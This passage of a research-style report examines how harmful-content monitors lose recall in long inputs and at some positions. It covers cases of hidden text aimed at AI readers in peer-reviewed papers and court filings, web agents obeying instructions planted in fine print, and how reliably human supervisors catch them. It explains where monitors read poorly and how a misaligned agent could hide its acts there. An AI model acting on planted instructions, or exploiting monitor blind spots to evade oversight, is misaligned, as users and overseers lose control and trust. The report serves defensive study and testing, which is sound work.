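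The kind of harmless text also affects recall. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on six guardrails with three other fillers. With ordinary chatbot conversations as filler, average recall fell from 69% at 250 words to 27% at 32,000. With computer code, it fell from 84% to 49%. In the main test, recall was about 2 to 4 percentage points higher with encyclopedia text on the same topic as the harmful passage than with text on random topics. Chen and colleagues think that related text makes the guardrail more sensitive to the subject. Similar filler had the opposite effect on some models in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where a model could mistake a neighbouring problem for the one it was supposed to solve. Ghorbanpour and Fraser took their filler from the same datasets as the harmful sentences, so their results may not apply to a harmful sentence in a business report or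 a program.

### Beginning, middle and end

To test the effect of position, the first version used inputs that were 1,500 tokens long and one-quarter harmful. The harmful sentences were either all in the first, second or last third of the list, or spread throughout it. LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 found the most harmful sentences when these were in the first third, fewer when they were in the second, and the fewest when they were in the last. When the harmful sentences were spread throughout the list, recall was close to the average for the three positions.

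Mistral was the exception, doing slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on toxic and offensive sentences, though not on hate speech. The first version also notes that, in longer inputs, performance was sometimes about as good in the middle as at the beginning. The revised version keeps the general finding that models prioritize harmful sentences placed earlier.

Detection declined steadily through the input and was worst at the end, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in the 2023 question-answering tests followed a U shape, recovering when the answer was at the end. The steady decline looks more like what the causal mask alone would produce, but several features of this test could also produce it.

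Ghorbanpour and Fraser put the instruction before the list, so the first sentences were also the closest to the definition of harm and the example. Their test therefore cannot show whether any advantage came from being early in the list or from being near the instruction. The harmful sentences were also densely packed. If a quarter of the input is harmful and all of that is in one third of the list, then three-quarters of that third is harmful. The model was given a concentrated block of abuse in about four pages of text, and the results might be quite different for a lone harmful sentence in the same place.

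Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that Mistral's result comes from sliding-window attention, in which each position can draw only on a fixed number of tokens before it. They think this covers the middle of a text more densely than the start. This explanation is doubtful for inputs this short, because the original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, more than twice the length of the whole input.

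Chen and colleagues tested single harmful passages at five positions in much longer texts and found a different pattern, which depended on whether a user or a model had written the text. In users' messages, average recall was higher at the two ends than in between, by 7 percentage points at 250 words and 31 points at 16,000 words. At 32,000 words, recall at the end dropped from 55% to 31%, and the advantage of that position largely disappeared. In models' replies, recall was highest at the beginning at every length and no better at the end than in the middle. They attribute the difference to the chat format, arguing that guardrails check either end of a user's turn for a request, but check mainly the opening of a reply for signs of whether the model complied.

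Detection was good at the beginning of the input in both experiments, but at the end it was good only for some kinds of text and some lengths. A developer who has tested a monitor on users' messages therefore can't assume it will miss harmful content in the same places when it reads an agent's output.

### Explicit and implicit harm

All three models detected explicit harm better than implicit harm in 1,500-token inputs where a quarter of the content was harmful. The same gap appears on single sentences, so it does not require a long input. The next table gives recall on single sentences in the first version, for explicit and then implicit harm, from tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences.

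| Sentences | LLaMA-3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 99% / 97% | 98% / 88% | 99% / 95% |
| Offensive | 94% / 81% | 87% / 59% | 90% / 72% |
| Hateful | 96% / 88% | 89% / 69% | 98% / 89% |

The gap is widest for Qwen2.5, the model that raised the fewest false alarms. It found 87% of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of implicitly offensive ones. A model that flags sparingly will miss some offensive sentences, and the ones Qwen2.5 missed were mostly those that required inference.

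The first version compares explicit and implicit harm at only one length, so it doesn't show whether detection of implicit harm also declines more as a text grows. That would matter for monitoring agents, because a harmful command may contain no offensive or alarming words. A monitor can recognise such a command only from its effects and the user's request.

### How far the results reach

All the models date from 2024 and are small by the standards of late 2026, but we can't tell from size and age alone how well a monitor will handle long inputs. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a guardrail with 20 billion parameters, lost only 15 percentage points of recall between 250 and 32,000 words, compared with an average loss of 50. LlamaGuard4, with 12 billion parameters, lost 48 points and ended with 7% recall. How a developer trained a monitor may matter as much as its size, and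 neither experiment can replace testing the particular monitor in use.

The experiment's lists of unrelated posts are less realistic than its choice of models. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that such lists could make detection easier, because the model does not have to follow a narrative to find the harm. They could also make it harder, because in a real discussion the surrounding messages often clarify what a veiled remark means. The datasets had been public for years before these models appeared, so some of the sentences may have been in the training data, which would make recall higher than it would be on new material.

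The experiment also had no adversary. The harmful sentences in each list were chosen at random, and their writers had posted them for other people to read, without thinking about a monitor. The recall figures therefore measure detection of harm that nobody was trying to hide, and recall could be lower for an author who was trying to hide it.

Much stronger models have a related weakness. In 2026, frontier models used as monitors missed harmful actions more often in long agent transcripts than in short ones, and most often when the actions were in the middle. Remedies helped only partly.

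## Text hidden from people and written for machines, in courts and peer review

The people who wrote the posts in the content-moderation experiment were not trying to get past a monitor. Since 2025, however, researchers, lawyers and a litigant have hidden text from people and addressed it to AI systems. These cases show how hidden text is discovered and how courts and conferences punish it. They are not evidence of a position effect in a model, because software could easily extract the words.

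### Instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers now submit reviews written by a language model, often against the rules. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden instructions to such models in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes the newspaper's count of 17 papers, most of them in computer science, with lead authors from 14 institutions in Asia and the United States.

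A few days later, Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases from the known instructions and found them in 18 papers. Ten contained a request for a favourable review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline of the review that the authors wanted. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites.

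The true number may be much higher. An author can put an instruction in the copy sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly. A search for known phrases also misses instructions that are worded differently.

One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the instruction as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. On this account, the hidden text was a trap that could affect only reviews handed to AI, because an honest reviewer would never see it.

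Lin rejects this defence because the instructions in all 18 papers, if followed, would help the author. A real trap would tell the AI to write something neutral or plainly wrong, such as a review of a different paper, and so expose the reviewer without helping the author. A favourable review is also poor evidence of AI use, since people write those too. Not every reviewer who used AI broke a rule. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals, in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

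Lin is more cautious about motive, because the near-identical wording suggests that authors copied from one another. In the abstract of the article's first version, from July 2025, Lin described "research misconduct" and an intent to manipulate. In the version published in 2026, Lin calls hiding such text a questionable research practice, a lesser category that doesn't require proof of intent.

### The labour court in Parauapebas

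News of hidden text in academic work led Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, to ask whether litigants might try the same thing. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, he pointed out that a judge and the court's AI tool might then be reading different documents. He called this a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

A Brazilian court had such a case within about a year. On 12 May 2026 the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for severance pay, overtime and other entitlements. The claim was worth 842,500.87 reais, according to an article from OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar association. The opening petition contained a hidden command, which according to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) told any AI tool to prepare only a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged.

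Brazil's labour courts have a generative AI tool called Galileu, which helps judges and their staff draft rulings. Marques writes in *Prompt injection* that Galileu found the hidden text, and Lerer adds in *When Text Became a Weapon* that this happened before any judge had read the file. The judge fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about 84,250 reais between them. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that the court also referred them for professional discipline.

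Bush and Gray describe the court's own AI as the target. The command makes more sense if it was aimed at the defendant's lawyers, because preparing a defence is their job and not the court's. It could not have worked on them either, since, according to Lerer, the defendant never filed a response or came to the hearing. The court upheld part of the claim in the defendant's absence.

A technical note from CIJMG (2026), a study centre of the courts of Minas Gerais, Brazil, classifies hidden prompts as deliberate procedural fraud and treats the judge's caution in using AI as the most effective barrier against them. But caution would probably not have been enough in Parauapebas, where the software found text that a reader could not see. In July 2026, the state court of Acre adopted the note, along with a security protocol against prompt injection, in *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

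### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. He asked for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to take a required step, but the court's chief clerk refused. The hidden text appeared in a later attempt to get the same ruling.

Reports differ on the date of that attempt. Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* gives 26 July 2026, but the judge's decision gives 24 July, as quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). The rest of the chronology comes from Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026).

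| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Elliott files two documents containing hidden instructions to AI systems |
| 31 July | The court orders Elliott to explain them and warns against concealing text |
| After the warning | Elliott files a document with more hidden text, this time nonsense |
| 4 August | Elliott hides a greeting and a link to a comic video in two more filings, then attends the hearing |
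| 6 August | Judge Walter Spader withdraws Elliott's right to file electronically |

The instructions were for any AI system reading the documents to agree with Elliott and treat the clerk's refusal as a mistake that needed correcting. Spader was working through the file on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space in the two documents, where the invisible words took up room. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits the discovery to someone working for the court, without naming the judge. In both accounts, a person found the text by looking at the page.

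Kumar and Kumar (2026) note in *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* that the court does not use AI to review filings and that Spader had decided the motion from a printed copy. The instructions therefore had no effect on any ruling, but Spader held that the attempt was wrong in itself.

Connecticut's courts had adopted rules on generative AI only that June. Those rules deal with invented citations and other faulty output, but Elliott had tampered with the input (Ward, 2026, *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally*). Spader relied instead on the much older duties of good faith and candour, and on the court's authority over its own proceedings.

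*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) gives the reasoning at length. A court filing is addressed to the judge and the opposing party, and both must be able to assume that what they see is what the filer wrote. Elliott had sent "a second and hidden message" with the filing. Spader compared this to an ex parte communication, in which one side addresses the decision-maker privately and the other cannot answer. Elliott's message was more secret, since the judge could not see it either. Spader did not object to AI as such. He had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling, which he cited in support, and he pointed out that Elliott could have addressed any AI reader in plain, visible words.

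Elliott called the instructions an audit of whether the court was letting AI read its filings. In an email to 404 Media, Elliott argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI system would respond to it and so reveal that the court used one. But the court used no AI and discovered the text anyway. The argument also leaves out the defendant's lawyers, who might have used an AI tool to read the motion. It has the same weakness as the trap defence in peer review, because a successful audit would have produced an answer in Elliott's favour. Spader did not believe the explanation, and Elliott described the later messages as jokes.

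### Who noticed, and what the penalties could deter

All three discoveries depended on something the writers had missed or couldn't control. The scientists had left their instructions in public copies of their papers, which a search engine could index. The Brazilian lawyers filed theirs in a court whose AI tool could recognise them, and Elliott's instructions left gaps on the page. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text is a more systematic check, but nobody has reported doing this across a court's whole archive, so the known cases don't show how common hidden instructions are.

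*AI Prompt Injections*, an article for employers by the law firm Mintz, gives better figures for recruitment. It cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which contained text hidden from people and meant for screening software. More than 90% of these hidden passages listed invented skills, jobs or qualifications, or copied the job description. They gave no instructions, so a filter that looks only for commands would miss them.

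The penalties differ in whom they could deter. A fine works only if courts detect hidden text often enough. Suppose that undetected text would raise the chance of winning a claim like the one in Parauapebas by 5 percentage points, which would be worth about 42,000 reais, or half the fine. The lawyers and their client together would come out ahead on average if the chance of detection was below one in three. This calculation leaves out professional discipline, which could cost a lawyer far more than the fine. Professional discipline would not deter a litigant without a lawyer, such as Elliott, who has no licence to lose.

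Spader's penalty mainly prevents Elliott from repeating the prompt injection. Elliott can continue the lawsuit but must bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. Alston & Bird, another law firm, expects this to stop further prompt injections because they are digital by nature. Elliott objected that a scan of a paper filing could still carry text that people overlook. Printing removes anything that exists only in the electronic file, so the measure blocks most ways of hiding text, though perhaps not all.

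The penalty other litigants would face if caught now looks light. A lawyer writing for Above the Law called the response "remarkably mild". The text had influenced nobody, and Spader chose the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. Kumar and Kumar quote his remark that repetition after a warning calls for a firmer response.

Bush and Gray doubt that the same remedy would suit the US patent office, which charges $400 for paper filing. But applicants there have more to lose, because a patent becomes unenforceable if someone proves that hidden text was meant to deceive the office and that the patent would not have been granted without it. This could happen years later, when the patent may be worth far more than any fine.

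### Hidden phrases for reviewers at ICML 2026

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) themselves hid text in papers, to catch reviewers who used AI after promising not to. A strict policy prohibited language models, and a permissive one allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Reviewers stated which policy they wanted, and the organisers told each of them which one applied, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one.

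Many of the reviewers also had their own papers at stake. ICML required each paper's authors to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" to review other people's submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that a reviewer who broke the AI policy could have all their own papers rejected, regardless of merit.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference's statement (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), describes the method. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for a language model to include both phrases in its review. They then searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

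The organisers found and deleted 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to the strict policy. Of these people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

In an update on 26 March, Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review at one in 10,000. This is a family-wise error rate, meaning it covers all the reviews under the strict policy together.

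A rough calculation suggests that the figure is plausible. A list of 170,000 phrases yields about 14 billion different pairs. If an honest reviewer happened to use ten of the phrases, the review would contain 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the pair the organisers had picked for that paper would be about 3 in a billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, roughly the conference's total, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 4,000. The strict policy covered only some of those reviews, so the chance would be lower still.

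The error rate covers only coincidental matches. A reviewer who discovered the instruction and quoted it in a complaint would also produce a match, so a person had to check. A low error rate also doesn't mean that the method caught most rule-breakers. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could easily get round it, and that it was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. It mainly caught people who gave a model the entire PDF and pasted its answer into the form.

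In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate were exactly 80%, the 795 detections would mean there were about 1,000 careless reviews like these. Nobody knows how many reviewers used AI more carefully.

### What the models did with hidden text

In the organisers' tests, models usually followed the hidden instructions. Lin cites earlier work in which text inserted into papers raised the average score in AI-written reviews from 5.34 to 7.99.

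A model's failure to obey a hidden instruction is harder to interpret. The software may not have extracted the text from the PDF, or the model may have recognised the instruction and disregarded it. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporters then asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, but an answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what it had noticed the first time. In Lin's tests, hidden instructions made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for a critical review.

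Lin, the conference organisers and 404 Media did not vary where the hidden text appeared in a document, so none of these results measures the effect of its position.

### The dispute over hidden phrases

ICML's hidden phrases exposed AI use and, unlike the hidden text in the 18 papers, did not benefit whoever placed them. Lin recommends that journals do something similar. The reviewers had also agreed to the rule in advance. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, said in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. However, Shah led the effort and cited no survey.

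The penalty can also fall on people who did nothing wrong, because a paper with several authors can be rejected when only one of them broke the promise. The organisers claimed only that the flagged reviewers had used a language model at some point, not that their reviews were bad or that they had meant to cheat. The advance warning partly addresses the unfairness to co-authors, who could have known that their paper depended on a colleague's conduct.

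Much of the public criticism concerns NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, whose organisers adopted the method later in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that setting traps on the assumption of bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, considers hidden prompts a poor mechanism that does not address the larger problems of peer review.

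Auer sometimes converts papers into another file format to review them, which made the hidden text in one paper visible. He assumed that the authors had written it and recommended rejection, then withdrew the objection when he found similar text in a second paper. Reviewers who see only one such paper may make the same mistake and never realise it. The NeurIPS committee says it has told reviewers who report the text not to penalise the authors, but reviewers who don't report it don't get that message. Announcing the method to everyone would protect the authors but also warn the reviewers whom the organisers are trying to catch, so the committee declined to discuss the details.

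## Web agents, fine print and the people supervising them

Fine print is visible on the page, unlike the instructions hidden in court filings and research papers, but few people read it. A web agent, an AI that operates websites by clicking and typing, may act on fine print its user never looks at. To find out how often this happens, Chen, Ma and colleagues put unwanted instructions into privacy policies and gave the same pages to agents and to people (*The Obvious Invisible Threat*, 2025).

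### The same pages for agents and people

Chen and colleagues took 39 tasks on 19 real websites, including those of airlines, health services and government offices. They made six manipulated versions of each task, for a total of 234 pages. One version put the unwanted instruction in a privacy policy. Another openly asked for personal data that the task did not require. A third had a paid subscription already selected.

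Six agents attempted every page. One was Operator, a commercial product from OpenAI, and the other five were general models working through the same browser software. All six saw the pages as screenshots and were instructed to protect the user's privacy. Thirty-nine people each did six tasks, one for each type of manipulation, using a fictional person's data. They were also told to avoid privacy violations. The table shows how often three of the manipulations worked, and how often the agent or person completed the task on the fine-print pages. The figures also appear in a shorter paper with the same title by Chen, Zhang and colleagues.

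| | Fine print | Open request for data | Subscription left on | Fine-print tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 8% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% | 97% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 77% | 87% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% | 100% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 18% | 95% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 26% | 100% | 74% |
| People | 90% | 74% | 77% | 100% |

The fine-print rates for agents and people are not strictly comparable, because an agent counted as manipulated if it carried out the instruction in the policy, while a person counted if they agreed to the policy and then entered private data that the task did not call for. Of the 39 people, 38 agreed and 35 then entered such data. Most had probably not read the policy, but Chen and colleagues could not confirm how closely anyone had looked at it.

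Their explanation is that people look at what stands out, while agents give all visible text equal weight. The experiment did not test this, because it never varied the prominence of the same instruction. Five of the six agents obeyed the fine print more often than the open request, but the two differed in both wording and placement.

The subscription result is also uncertain. The paper's table gives the share of people who left it on as 77%, but its text gives 36% and concludes that people are more cautious than agents about such defaults. If 77% is right, the difference between people and agents is much smaller, and Operator did slightly better than people.

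Operator resisted the fine print best, but it completed fewer than half the tasks. It stopped or asked the user whenever it met sensitive information, even when the task required it. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute its resistance to general caution rather than a better understanding of the page.

### Results on newer agents

The models in that study came out between May 2024 and March 2025, so they are old by late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the fine-print test on 2026 agents. The closest later test is in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which uses 300 computer tasks that all begin with a harmless request from the user. Thirteen of them involve deceptive agreements. Two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted harmfully in 8 and 10 of the 13, and each of six open models did so in all 13. A task counted if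 the agent did harm in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions planted in long documents, using papers to review, résumés to screen, emails to summarise and code to check. With the strongest of the simple attacks, GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, produced the attacker's preferred result in 61% of cases, compared with 8% when the documents contained no attack.

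*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer web agents in nine simulated shops. The shops' design favoured certain products, for example through sponsored placement or costs that appeared only late in the purchase, but the shops gave the agents no instructions. Across five model families, agents bought the product that best fitted the user's request in 78.6% of attempts in neutral shops and 17.3% in shops that steered them. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

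In the general-retail shop, more reasoning raised the same model's score under steering from 51.7% to 90.0%. But when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, the model never bought the best product in 50 attempts, because it always stopped on the first page.

Li and colleagues also moved an inferior product to a sponsored place near the top of the results. Agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts before the move and in all 60 afterwards, and purchases rose from 0 to 48. Prominence therefore affected what the agents chose as well as what they saw, which suggests that they don't weigh all text equally.

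Researchers disagree about whether stronger models resist manipulation better. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), manipulative designs worked more often on larger models and on models that reason, whereas in CAVEAT the larger and newer models generally did better. The two studies used different models and measured different things. *DECEPTICON* also tested 200 people, who fell for the designs in 31.0% of tasks on generated pages and 33.4% on pages from real websites, while agents fell for them in more than 70% of tasks on both kinds of page.

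### People watching an agent

Chen and colleagues concluded that human oversight offers limited protection, but the people in their study worked alone and never watched an agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested supervision directly. They built 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design. In the first phase, six agents worked on these sites unsupervised. In the second, 22 people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of the agent Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it run to signal approval, or skip the rest to signal disagreement. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

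Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the design when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks, but that count includes ties. Their results show that people did better when supervising in ten tasks, equally well in four and worse in two. The next table gives the share of people who avoided each of six designs.

| Design | Working alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the shopping cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
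| Harmful option already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded option | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information made to look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from only about eleven people, so the smaller differences may be chance.

Supervisors mostly caught departures from what they expected. For example, some skipped the rest of a recording when the agent did not scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided the manipulation even when they had not identified it. But they lost nothing by skipping a recording, while a real user who stops an agent loses the purchase or has to finish the task themselves.

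Some of the improvement also came from the agent. When Operator worked alone in the first phase, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five, in the last rows of the table, had the lowest avoidance rates under supervision. Tang and colleagues compared supervised runs with people working alone, so their figures do not measure how much a supervisor adds to the agent's performance.

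The interviews suggest why supervisors missed things. They tended to follow the agent's path and ignore the rest of the page. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between a panel showing the agent's plan and one showing its actions, and often missing what it did. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice because the screen did not explain it, and this took their attention away from the page. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone.

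Some failures came from habits that supervisors already had. Participants accepted the unnecessary registration because they were used to it from other websites. An agent's request for confirmation does not help much if the person would agree without reading.

Some designs also fool both people and agents, and a human supervisor is least useful against those. In *SusBench*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran 313 tasks on 55 real websites and found both groups especially susceptible to preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information.

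A more recent experiment shows how much supervisors depend on a visible sign of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote computer code. They readily noticed faulty code when an automatic check failed. When the code was wrong but passed the check, they corrected 28 of 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, although their instructions had warned that the check covered only basic functions.

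A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They corrected 12 of 24 silent faults in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. People who caught a silent fault also spent longer on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. These faults were programming errors rather than manipulation, but a supervisor also sees no failed check when an agent accepts a bad term on a website.

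### What an outsider needs from two readers

An outsider succeeds only if the agent uses the planted text and whoever reviews the agent's work misses it:

*chance of success = chance that the agent acts on the text × chance that the reviewer misses it when the agent has acted*

Suppose the reviewer is a monitor. The agent and the monitor each use 90% of the passages in positions they read well and 30% of those in positions they read badly. The agent acts on every instruction it uses, the monitor flags every instruction it uses, and their failures are independent.

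| At the place where the text stands | Agent acts | Monitor misses | Outsider succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read well | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Both read badly | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Only the monitor reads well | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Only the agent reads well | 90% | 70% | 63% |

If both models are weak in the same place, the agent will often miss the text that the monitor misses. The outsider then succeeds in 21% of attempts, compared with 63% when only the monitor is weak, so a shared weakness limits an outsider but doesn't make that part of the text safe. The 21% assumes that the two models fail independently, which may not be true in practice. Two copies of one model with the same input would tend to overlook the same passages, which would bring the figure closer to zero.

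An agent and its reviewer read a page most differently when the reviewer is a person. In the fine-print study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the planted instruction in 29 of 39 cases, and 38 of 39 people agreed to the policies that contained such instructions. Someone who reviews an agent's pages as casually as they read their own would have stopped few of these attacks. The difference is greatest when text is hidden in a file, because the person cannot see it at all.

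An agent and its monitor can also differ if the agent sees a screenshot of a page and the monitor gets only the extracted words. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier refused and gave it a list of steps in place of the user's original request. It acted harmfully in 79% of them, compared with 28% when it got the original request in the same experiment. A monitor that receives only part of a task may likewise lack the context to recognise the harm.

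Length can also make a monitor miss what the agent notices. The agent may act on a single page, while the monitor sees that page as a small part of a long transcript. As LongGuard's tests showed, harmless text around a harmful passage can sharply lower recall. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors of planted instructions on long documents. Four raised few or no false alarms, but two of these missed every attack, and the other two missed between 13% and 98% of attacks, depending on the kind of document.

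When a planted instruction fails, it may leave little trace in the agent's behaviour. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined planted instructions that agents had read but not successfully carried out. GPT-5.4 ignored 67% of them and openly rejected 33%, while the older GPT-4o openly rejected fewer than 1%. When an agent ignores the text, the outsider who planted it gains nothing, but the user gets no warning and the text remains for the next agent to read.

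None of this limits a misaligned agent that wants to hide its own act, because only the monitor has to fail. In the example above, such an agent would escape detection in 70% of cases wherever the monitor reads poorly, even if the agent reads poorly there too.

### Testing the agent and the monitor together

Prompt injection benchmarks from 2026, including *Where You Inject Matters* and *LongPIBench*, give conflicting results on whether and how an injection's position matters. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent or a monitor has only one weak position, or that both are weak in the same position. They need to test several positions and give each model the version and length of text it will receive in use.

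They also need to record, for every run, both whether the agent acted on the planted instruction and whether the monitor missed it. Suppose the agent acts on half of the instructions and the monitor misses half. Those two averages are the same whether the monitor misses only the instructions the agent ignores, in which case no harmful act goes undetected, or exactly the ones it obeys, in which case half of all attempts succeed.

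## Licences and company reports that few people read

In the fine-print experiment, 38 of 39 people accepted a privacy policy that most of them had probably not read. They had little to lose because they were using a fictional person's data, but people who shop with their own money read even less.

### How many shoppers open the licence

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used browsing records from January 2007. A research company had recruited American households to install a program that logged every web page they visited and how long they spent there. Of these, 45,091 visited the website of at least one of 66 software companies. Each company published its licence, the contract that governs use of the software, but did not make buyers click through it before paying, so anyone who opened a licence had chosen to.

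Bakos and colleagues counted a licence as opened if someone stayed on its page for at least one second. Many visitors were not shopping, so the researchers used several definitions of a shopper. The table covers the 56 companies that charged for their software.

| Who counts as a shopper | Visits | Licence opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who viewed at least two pages | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
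| Anyone who viewed at least five pages | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
| Anyone who started to pay | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |
| The same, combining each person's visits over the month | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

At most, about two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence, and fewer read it. Those who opened one spent a median of 29 seconds on it, while the average licence is 2,277 words long and takes eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers rarely learned about the terms elsewhere. Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular consumer and technology sites and found only three shoppers who had looked at anything about licences. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, and again one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence.

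People can also miss what is on the screen in front of them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. The median participant spent 14 seconds on them, according to the follow-up study, *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022). Under these terms, NameDrop could pass users' data to their employers and to the US National Security Agency, and would take their first-born child as payment. Almost all participants (98%) missed these clauses, including most of the 7% who refused the terms.

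The follow-up tested 500 people aged 50 or over, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". They had little reason for caution, since they believed they were reviewing a new site and could delete their accounts afterwards. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence about how people treat a harsh term that a company could enforce. The reading times are better evidence, because nobody can read thousands of words in a minute or two.

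Shorter policies might not help much. Obar (2016) argued in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner that people go online to do something other than read policies, and treat any policy as an obstacle, whatever its length.

### Can a few careful buyers protect everyone?

Even if almost nobody reads a contract, there may be limits on what its author can put in it. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) gave the best-known reason to think so. It argued that regulators should ask whether the market as a whole produces competitive prices and terms, rather than whether the typical buyer is informed.

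Suppose a seller offers everyone the same contract and can't tell which buyers read it. Bad terms save the seller money on every sale, but buyers who read them go to a competitor. If enough buyers do, the seller loses more on those lost sales than it saves on the rest, so it offers good terms to everyone, including people who never read them. Lawyers call this the informed-minority argument, and it has influenced debates about whether governments should regulate standard contracts.

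How many careful buyers are enough? If readers buy only when the terms are good, and other people buy regardless, the answer is:

*share of readers needed = extra cost of good terms per sale / profit per sale with bad terms*

Bakos and colleagues estimated that one valuable term, a year of maintenance and support, costs roughly 20% of the product's price. An additional copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so the profit on a sale is close to the full price, and about a fifth of buyers would have to read the licence for the term to pay for itself. Around one in 1,000 did, a 200th of the share needed. At the highest estimate of readership, 0.17%, good terms would pay for themselves only if they cost less than 0.17% of the price, which is 11 cents for a product at the median price of $64.

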